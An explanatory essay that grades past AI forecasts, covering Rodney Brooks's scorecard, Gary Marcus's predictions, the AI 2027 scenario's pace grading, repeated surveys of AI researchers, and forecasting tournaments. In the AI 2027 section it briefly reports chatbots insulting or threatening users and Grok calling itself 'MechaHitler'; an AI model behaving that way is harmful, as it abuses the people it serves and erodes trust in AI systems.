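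Brooks will now also track five predictions for the decade to 2036, which have few thresholds and no dates within the decade. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands". He adds that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so it is hard to think of a result short of human-level hands that would count as a miss. A much easier prediction to test is that Google's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and that "no one else matters". A third company with a large driverless service would prove him wrong.

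### When is a taxi driverless?

Brooks's NET date that came closest to failing was 2032, for driverless taxis carrying passengers between "arbitrary" points in a big American city, even if only within a limited area. By the end of 2024, Waymo was selling rides across San Francisco in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and Brooks acknowledged that the service looked and felt like what he had described, eight years early.

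Instead of marking it as a miss, Brooks (2025) added a grade called "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have arrived early but is not what companies had promised. He objects that Waymo's cars depend on people. Remote staff don't steer, but they tell a stuck car what to do, such as to change lanes and go around a truck that isn't going to move. Reports at the time put these interventions at one every mile or two. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to do things like close a door that a passenger left open.

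An incident in December 2025 supports his view. A power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars were cautious at more than 7,000 dark signals, often asking a human to confirm before crossing. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, stationary cars blocked intersections, and Waymo paused the service. The human helpers were clearly necessary, and their wages matter because the technology's commercial purpose was to remove the cost of a driver.

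The case against Brooks is that his 2018 prediction did not mention remote helpers, and most people then would probably have called a car with an empty driver's seat driverless. His other complaint, that the cars choose their own stopping places and rarely drop him at his house, has more basis in his prediction, which specified "arbitrary" locations, but a ride that ends half a block from home is still a taxi ride.

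A rule written in 2018, such as a maximum number of remote interventions per hundred miles, could have settled this. Brooks now calls the intervention rate the key metric for the industry, though the companies don't publish it.

In mid-2026 he relaxed the definition for his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He wrote that cars with remote helpers could now count, although he had originally meant truly driverless ones. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026, so it would have had to reach 50 within one more year for the looser definition to matter. Brooks therefore kept the strict definition where a loose one would have made his prediction wrong, and used the loose one where it could not change the result. He is open about both choices. Still, hemming and hawing applies only to things that seem to arrive early,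 which is the only way a NET date can fail.

### The conversational agent and the "next big thing"

Brooks is just as strict when it counts against him. In 2018 he predicted a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repetitive patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and gave 2025 for deployed systems. In January 2024 he wrote that half of this had happened. People could talk aloud to ChatGPT and it did not repeat itself in recognizable ways, but it had no memory beyond the current conversation. Two years later he graded the 2025 date as too optimistic, because language models would still need some form of memory for past episodes and probably continuous updating.

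A more lenient grader might have accepted a chatbot that saves notes about a user and looks them up later, and marked his prediction correct. So he does not simply pick whichever definition improves his score. For both the taxis and the agent, he asks whether the machine really has the ability or only appears to, which makes progress look slower than it would to a typical user.

He was less strict about his 2018 prediction that something generally agreed to be the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. He answers "No and yes" to whether he saw large language models coming. He says yes because they became the accepted big thing in 2023 and the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017, and no because he had no idea that it would be language models. As late as the start of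 2023, he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He also admits that he was lucky with the date.

But language models are deep learning. He himself says developers build them on the same kind of network, with many more layers. If a car with remote helpers isn't driverless, a very large neural network probably isn't "beyond deep learning" either. On that reading, the first date would still be right and the second would still be open, since nothing beyond deep learning had taken over before 2023.

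The biggest surprise he reports is the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026, an increase of 38% a year. He had made no prediction about the Falcon 9, so its growth did not affect his score. He also says he nearly predicted in 2018 when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but dropped the idea because he knew nothing about pricing it. That was sensible, but a scorecard includes only the questions its owner chose to ask.

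His overall verdict, that the predictions "held up pretty well" and were "a little too optimistic", rests mostly on predictions about cars, robots and rockets. Only a couple of his rows concern what software can do with language, and none covers when AI would write programs or do mathematics. His record is good evidence that machines in the physical world arrive late, but it has little bearing on whether he would have underestimated language models. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly all forecasters had expected too little progress over the 18 months to October 2026.

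### Gary Marcus's sixteen out of seventeen

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, also mostly predicts what will not happen. His *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) sorted the predictions by confidence. In a post at the end of the year, he counted sixteen of the seventeen "high confidence" predictions as correct, without saying which one had failed or how the other eight had done.

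Sixteen out of seventeen is 94%, which is what a calibrated forecaster would get if "high confidence" meant about 95%. But he never gave a probability. A forecaster whose "high confidence" predictions came true 85% of the time would still get sixteen or more right out of seventeen about one time in four.

Marcus's list was also fairly safe. His first prediction was that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025, a response to Elon Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Few others expected AI to advance that quickly. Even the AI 2027 scenario, one of the fastest detailed forecasts published, put superintelligence two years later.

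He also predicted that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his public bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. This was a better prediction because it set a number that a strong model could have exceeded. He reports that no system solved more than four and perhaps none solved any, though "perhaps" suggests that the grading took some judgment.

Other claims in his year-end review have no threshold. He writes that language models still aren't reliable, that GPT-5 was underwhelming and that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, "didn't turn out to be reliable", but he doesn't say how reliable an agent would have to be for that last claim to be false. The scenario, which comes from the opposite camp, had predicted that agents in 2025 would be impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. Its writers graded that prediction as broadly accurate, adding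 that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they expected. People with sharply different views of where AI was heading could therefore both mark themselves right about agents in 2025, so the prediction does little to decide between their views.

His list for 2026 is mixed so far:

- **No AGI in 2026 or 2027.** The 2026 half looks safe with less than a month to go. The 2027 half no longer does. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.
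- **Domestic humanoid robots will be "all demo and very little product".** Brooks's mid-2026 post supports this. He describes the "homes" in company videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. But he is no neutral judge, since Marcus cites him as an authority for the prediction.
- **Work on world models and neurosymbolic systems will escalate.** This is too vague to fail.
- **2025 will be remembered as the year of the peak bubble.** The early evidence went the other way. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites Reuters for a valuation of OpenAI at $840 billion in February 2026, against $500 billion the previous October. Marcus had allowed for this by adding that valuations might rise before they fall, which means that no rise can refute him.
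- **AI will be an issue in the midterm elections.** This was right, as the *State of AI Report*'s evidence on data centers had already suggested.

He ended by predicting that the list would do worse than the 2025 list because the field had become more open to new ideas. Forecasters rarely predict their own scores. This prediction looks likely to be right, although he expected progress to come from alternatives to language models.

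### AI 2027, graded by speed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates its own programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. It includes numbers for specific dates, covering benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other quantities. These can turn out too high or too low, so the record can show a bias in either direction.

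The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of its scenario in February 2026. For each numerical prediction, it estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Its overall estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace, so the nine months from publication to the end of 2025 brought about as much progress as the scenario had predicted for six.

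A pace can be turned into dates by stretching the scenario's calendar from its starting point in April 2025:

$$\text{new date} = 2025.25 + \frac{\text{scenario date} - 2025.25}{\text{pace}}$$

At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from the start to the end of 2027 becomes late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

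The individual results varied widely.

| Forecast | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

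If the forecasts in this table are scored as hits or misses, only the revenue forecast was right. The pace method keeps more information, because it distinguishes a valuation that came four months late from a benchmark on which progress was only 2.5 of the 13 points expected. But it never counts a forecast as a failure. A forecast that comes true ten years late just has a low pace, and the authors set no threshold below which they would call the scenario wrong.

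The overall figure also depends on how the authors average. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly kept pace. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. They chose this method because they consider computing power a less direct sign of AI progress than capability. That is sensible, and it also gives their own scenario a lower score.

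For one metric, the forecasters had to decide which version of their prediction to grade. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI model's time horizon, the length of software task that it completes at a stated success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their April 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. By the first comparison, the forecast was almost exactly right. By the second, it expected growth about 50% faster than what occurred.

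The lowest score was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the company's own research software work. After the authors wrote the scenario, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. That result led the authors to lower their estimate of uplift as of early 2025. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of them explains that the 17% pace figure comes mostly from this lower starting estimate and much less from slow growth afterwards. Replying to a reader on its own blog, the AI Futures Project said the grade was arguably too harsh for the same reason.

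### Was the scenario a forecast?

In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, the authors say that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster thinks AGI could come soon or could take decades, the most likely year will be earlier than the median. On that view, the authors expected reality to run behind the scenario, and a pace of 65% doesn't by itself show that they were too optimistic.

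According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median forecast of 2030 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The scenario put this in March 2027. Reaching it in 2030 would have meant progress at about 40% of the scenario's pace. Progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted but faster than Lifland's median implied.

Critics quote AI 2027's 65% as proof of hype, but the figure grades a scenario that its writers did not consider the middle of their range. The scenario is known mainly for its date, though, and few readers would have guessed that one author's median was three years later.

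The authors judged most of the descriptive passages to be on pace. They cited ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, as a match for their description of personal-assistant agents that struggle to find users. They conceded that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it.

Readers objected to some of the other grades. The authors counted dangerous biological knowledge as on track because Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their safety levels. One reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level. Another asked how the passages about "Agent-1", the fictional company's late-2025 model, could be mostly right. According to the authors' own graph, that model could do tasks that take a person between one week and one month, which no real system could do.

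The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted or threatened users unprompted. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario excluded behavior that users had encouraged, but users had prompted only part of Grok's behavior. The authors called the incident a potential counterexample without deciding whether it was one.

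### The grade rises, then the estimate jumps

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their earlier grade in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, putting the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. At 75%, the formula above gives mid-2027 as the point when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

The two grades aren't directly comparable because the second leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which had gone well. It also splits uplift into separate public and internal figures. The authors now consider their prediction about public attention to AI their largest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no change, though they wonder whether they should have picked a different measure. They considered the early 2026 chapter, which was about automated coding, very accurate.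 The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, since it had China merging its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened.

Their own forecasts also changed. Their expected dates got later during 2025, and by February 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030.

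Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. Everyone in the group now expects that in 2027 a company will be able to replace its human researchers entirely, unless it deliberately slows down.

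This is the most significant miss in the AI 2027 record, and it was in the opposite direction from the one the authors had graded in February. It is also less certain than the benchmark and revenue results. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the authors published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors. If the estimate is right, the April 2025 scenario was closer to the truth than the slower forecasts its authors adopted after nine months of checking it.

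## The repeated surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) records the judgment of AI researchers as a group, rather than one person's judgment as scorecards like Brooks's do. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. Respondents say when they expect machines to outdo humans at everything, a prediction nobody can grade yet. They also give dates for more than thirty narrower tasks, and AI has since done many of them.

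*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey for which Grace's team wrote to 1,634 authors from the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The team surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2022, then added four more venues in 2023 and offered each respondent $50. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question, on full automation of labor, is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

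| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Another 1,580 researchers answered the survey in 2024. AI Impacts titled its results page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

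Critics often object that 15% is a low response rate. Grace's *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's method cites Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but would predict about 10% for a mailing of more than 20,000 people. Her invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so few people could have let their views about AI risk decide whether they answered. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. She found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates answered at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a more complete response would probably have brought the predicted dates forward a little.

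It is harder to know what a change between surveys means, because most of the respondents are different people each time. Only 45 of those who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Zhang and colleagues did go back to some of the 2016 respondents three years later, and report in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that the group's date for HLMI had slipped from 2062 to 2076. Researchers they contacted for the first time said 2060. The same people therefore moved fourteen years later in a period when, judging by the newcomers, the field had hardly moved at all. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that Zhang's team had reworded many of the questions. (The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* avoids the problem by questioning the same people repeatedly.)

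### From three answers to one year

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimate how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent therefore gives three points on a curve of probability against time.

The analysts then fit a smooth curve from a standard family, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They choose the curve that makes the squared gaps between stated and fitted probabilities as small as possible. If $F_i(t)$ is the fitted probability for respondent $i$ that HLMI is feasible by year $t$, the combined forecast is the plain average over all $n$ respondents:

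$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The headline year is the one in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%, even if no individual researcher gives that year a 50% chance. For example, if one researcher gives 2047 a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%.

The wording of the question has a large effect on the answers. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving typically said in 20 years. Those asked how likely it was by a given date typically said 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the 50% point at 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second, or 2040 and 2057. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so the groups should have held about the same views. Grace and colleagues don't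 know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives 2047.

This matters because a forecaster is calibrated only if the stated probabilities mean something stable. A researcher who would say "50% in 20 years" or "30% in 20 years" depending on how the question is phrased has at best a vague idea of the probability. Long before the latest surveys, Grace made a similar point when she told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide*, that people should treat such guesses as only weak evidence.

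### Every task, or every job

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is even larger, at 69 years in 2023, and it has been more than sixty years in all three surveys in the table. Because jobs consist of tasks, it is hard to see which job would take another seven decades to automate once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet in 2023 the researchers asked about tasks gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while those asked about jobs gave full automation less than a 20% chance by the same year. If the questions describe the same event, the two groups can't both be calibrated.

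The 69-year gap has some innocent explanations, though none seems likely to be large enough to explain it. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all jobs, researchers estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. They may also picture physical work more readily, or think about when employers would actually replace people, although the question says to consider only feasibility.

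Before giving a date for full automation, respondents name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. In 2023 the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so these researchers may have judged how hard the work is to automate by how hard it is for people.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and noted that news coverage and other reports had used the HLMI date far more often than the date for automating all jobs. He combined the two questions into one forecast, took the median of the individual curves instead of their average, and used more flexible curves that pass through all three of each person's points. A gamma curve can match only two of them. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150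 years, the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. The combined forecast gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

The same answers can give 2047 or 2073, depending on the analyst. The 26-year difference is twice the much-reported shift between 2022 and 2023. But the 2073 date doesn't show that 2047 was a mistake. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement and "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is most confident that reports should show how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and a quarter gave it more than 60%.

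AI Impacts sensibly plans to use his code for later surveys, but anyone comparing surveys will need to apply the same method to all of them. Otherwise, a change in the analysis will look like a change in researchers' views.

### The thirteen-year jump

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The shift is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was statistically significant among respondents who were asked for dates (p = 0.0001). The addition of four venues to the survey probably doesn't explain it either, because authors from those venues held much the same views as those from the original two. The obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys.

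Calibrated forecasters routinely revise their forecasts after surprising news. But their revisions should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to give an earlier date soon should give it now. Large moves in one direction suggest that the original forecast ignored something knowable.

The jump in years overstates how much opinion changed. Interpolating between the published 10% and 50% dates suggests that the 2022 respondents gave HLMI roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The 2023 respondents gave it 50%, ten percentage points more. For a calibrated forecaster who starts at probability $p$, the squared revisions up to the moment the question is settled should add up, on average, to $p(1-p)$. Here that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or about 0.01 a year if spread evenly over the 25 years to 2047. A single ten-point revision has a square of 0.01, so the 2023 change was about the size this rule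 predicts for an ordinary year.

The small change over the six years before the 2023 jump is odder than the jump itself. The same interpolation gives about 41% for HLMI by 2047 in the 2016 survey, so opinion had hardly changed by 2022, although researchers had invented the transformer and trained GPT-3 in the meantime. Under the rule, the forecast would typically move by around twenty points in six years. But the rule assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate, and it may not. Two large revisions could also have cancelled out. Still, the 2023 jump looks more like several years of updating done at once than an overreaction to ChatGPT.

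For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the average 50% date moved only 1.0 year earlier, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. The date for HLMI moved thirteen times as far, even though HLMI requires a machine to do all of those tasks and many others. Respondents' views seem to have been fairly stable about the next few years but much less stable about the middle of the century.

### Grading a milestone

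The tasks, or milestones, are the part of the survey that can be graded later. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not the lab chooses to. Once a task becomes feasible, the error is the year that happened minus the median year the experts gave. A negative error means the task became feasible sooner than they expected.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded the milestones in 2023 in the magazine *Asterisk*. *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the median dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys and his best estimate of when AI achieved each milestone. The achievement dates in the table are his, except for the theorems.

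| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved | Error, 2016 | Error, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | −5 | −4 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | 0 | −2 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | 0 | −8 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest | −40 or beyond | −11 or beyond |
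| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | +3 or more | Not yet due in 2023 |

The experts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to reach the Python milestone in ten years, and it took five. AI reached the theorem milestone by October 2026 at the latest, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, and it may well have done so earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse*.

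Angry Birds shows the main difficulty with this method. When an event is overdue, only the minimum error of the forecast is known, and that minimum grows each year. Statisticians call such data censored. A grader who leaves these events out keeps all the early ones but drops the latest, which makes the experts look too cautious. In Alexander's table, AI had achieved eleven of the 2016 milestones by 2023, on average 2.1 years before the median predicted date. Another five were overdue. Counting those five as though they had happened in 2023, the earliest date still possible, reduces the average for all sixteen to 0.8 years early. The true average must be less early than that, or late.

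The feasibility rule also makes some of the "late" grades doubtful. Labs have little commercial reason to build a champion Angry Birds player. If one of them could have done it within a year of deciding to, the milestone was met, and a grader waiting for a public victory could wrongly mark it late.

### Did the 2016 experts get it right?

Alexander first judged that the 2016 experts had got the pace of progress "just right". He counted six milestones that came earlier than predicted and six that came later. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range between the experts' 10% and 90% dates. He was astonished that they had picked 2023 for the history essay seven years in advance.

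The count doesn't match his table, which has six milestones early, two on time and eight late, if half a year counts as late. This doesn't hurt his conclusion much, since an average error near zero still suggests no strong directional bias. The range he calls a 90% confidence interval is an 80% one, because it leaves out 10% at each end. If the experts were calibrated, about three of the sixteen settled milestones would fall outside it, so one miss is a good result and perhaps a sign that the ranges are slightly too wide.

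In 2023, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, also described the 2016 experts as reasonably well calibrated, but reported that progress had been slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. The average hides this pattern because the errors cancelled out.

Some of the accuracy was probably also luck. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were 2026, exactly ten years away, including the dates for all six milestones that came early. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. Respondents seem to choose round numbers like these for milestones they find moderately hard, regardless of the survey year.

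Alexander came to much the same view after looking at the 2022 survey. Nine milestones had been achieved by the time he wrote, all of them before the 2022 experts' median dates and eight before even the 10% date. His 2022 table lists two others, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as unmet, although his 2016 table marks them as achieved. Counting both as achieved would make eleven early out of eleven. The 2022 experts also showed almost no ability to predict the order in which milestones would be achieved, with a correlation between the predicted and actual order of between 0.1 and 0.2.

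His explanation is that people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable. They say a hard-sounding task is "about six years" away in both 2016 and 2022. If it happens in 2022 or 2023, the same habit makes the first forecast look accurate and the second look far too late. He tested this by comparing the dates from the two surveys. Forecasters with a firm date in mind would have kept it, while those who always give the same number of years would have moved it six years later. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. Since AI had been improving quickly, the dates should, if anything, have moved earlier.

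One fair objection to the 2022 grades is that some of the milestones had already been achieved when the survey went out. Grace's team kept them so that the questions would match those of 2016. A researcher asked when AI will write simple Python code, a year after it has done so, might reasonably assume that the question means something harder. Alexander responds by pointing to the five milestones that his judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. The objection doesn't apply to these, and the experts' median forecasts put them four, five, five, nine and ten years away.

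But if the 2022 experts were applying a stricter standard than his judges, the 2016 experts may have been too, a possibility he doesn't pursue. If AI in 2022 could not yet write simple Python code reliably by that standard, the 2016 experts' date of 2026 might be about right and their date for the essay might be too early. The grades depend on who decides that AI "can" do something, as they did with Brooks and the driverless taxis.

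### How the milestones stand in late 2026

Ten years have passed since the 2016 survey, so much less of it is now censored. The experts' median dates gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of happening by the end of 2026. If the experts were calibrated, at least 14 of those 28 should be expected to have happened. Alexander counted 11 by 2023. AI systems now speak and translate fluently, so they have very probably met three more: translating as well as a fluent amateur, reading a text aloud in a voice that passes for human, and handling telephone banking. That would bring the total to 14. On the tasks they expected within a decade, the 2016 experts look about right, though their dates were perhaps a little late if the milestones are graded generously.

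The averaging method affects this test too. In the averaged curves that Grace's team published in 2017, only 20 milestones had at least even odds of being met within ten years, so the same outcome would look like somewhat faster progress than the experts expected. The unmet milestones probably include folding laundry as well as the best humans do and assembling any Lego set, which need better robot hands than Brooks says anyone has.

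Only four milestones in the 2016 survey had median dates after 2026, and the survey did badly on this group. AI reached the theorem milestone forty years before its median date. The experts expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2051, but systems that settle famous open problems can presumably do that now. The other two, writing a bestselling novel (2046) and deciphering an unknown language from something like the Rosetta Stone (2036), are harder to judge.

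Researchers made the same error in the 2023 survey, although they had much better information. They estimated that AI was 22 years from proving publishable theorems and 27 years from solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, so the 2023 estimate was about 24 years too late.

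The researchers' forecasts were not too late for every milestone. In 2023 they expected AI to need 19 years before it could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and it has not reached that milestone. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the original authors had rejected both results. AI has also not reached the milestone of installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which researchers expected in 17 years, a decade before they expected a machine to solve a Millennium problem.

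## Forecasting panels that compare experts with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run two projects that ask experts and superforecasters the same questions and pay them for accuracy. The surveys of conference authors, by contrast, pay people whether or not their answers turn out right. The institute's first project was a tournament in 2022, and 38 of its questions now have answers. The second is a monthly panel that began in June 2025. Most of the panel's questions are still open, but AI progress has already exceeded several of its forecasts.

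Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The company Good Judgment also gives the label to strong performers on its public forecasting site. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, but that evidence covers geopolitical questions.

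### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to forecast threats from AI, biology, climate change and nuclear war over periods of under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. Williams, in a post written with the Institute, counts 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on these risks. The Institute also asked a separate sample of college graduates some of the same questions.

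According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the forecasters worked through four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The Institute also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast. Rewarding these predictions matters because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked against outcomes in 2022.

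Some evidence suggests that asking people to predict other forecasters is a reasonable substitute for scoring them on outcomes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some people to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict the outcomes themselves under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group with neither incentive. The researchers could only make this comparison on questions whose answers they could check. The method may work less well on questions about the distant future, where a whole group can share a mistake for decades.

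The specialists were more worried about long-run threats than the superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts at persuasion did not materially move either side. Some of the reasons were practical. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question, waiting more than a week for feedback, and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

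The experts were also an unusual group. Other commenters on the announcement noted that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

### The four AI results

By mid-2025 the Institute could resolve 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The best-known results concern three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students at which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The benchmarks are MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems; MMLU, the 57-subject test described earlier; and QuALITY, which tests the comprehension of long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right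 and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each figure is most naturally read as the probability of a result at least as good as the real one. The figures should not be graded as ordinary yes-or-no forecasts, because the forecasters did not know in advance which score would define the event. A calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with an average near 50%. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or lower about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or lower about 4% of the time.

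The four questions were not independent, since a stronger language model raises the scores on all three benchmarks. If we treat them as two separate tests, the chances become about 2% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. So the superforecasters almost certainly expected too little progress. The experts probably did too, but four questions are too few to rule out bad luck.

### Equal accuracy, and worse than a simple rule

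People usually quote the 9.7% without the report's overall results. Across all 38 questions, which also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

The superforecasters therefore must have made up elsewhere for what they lost on AI. One likely place is climate technology:

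| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

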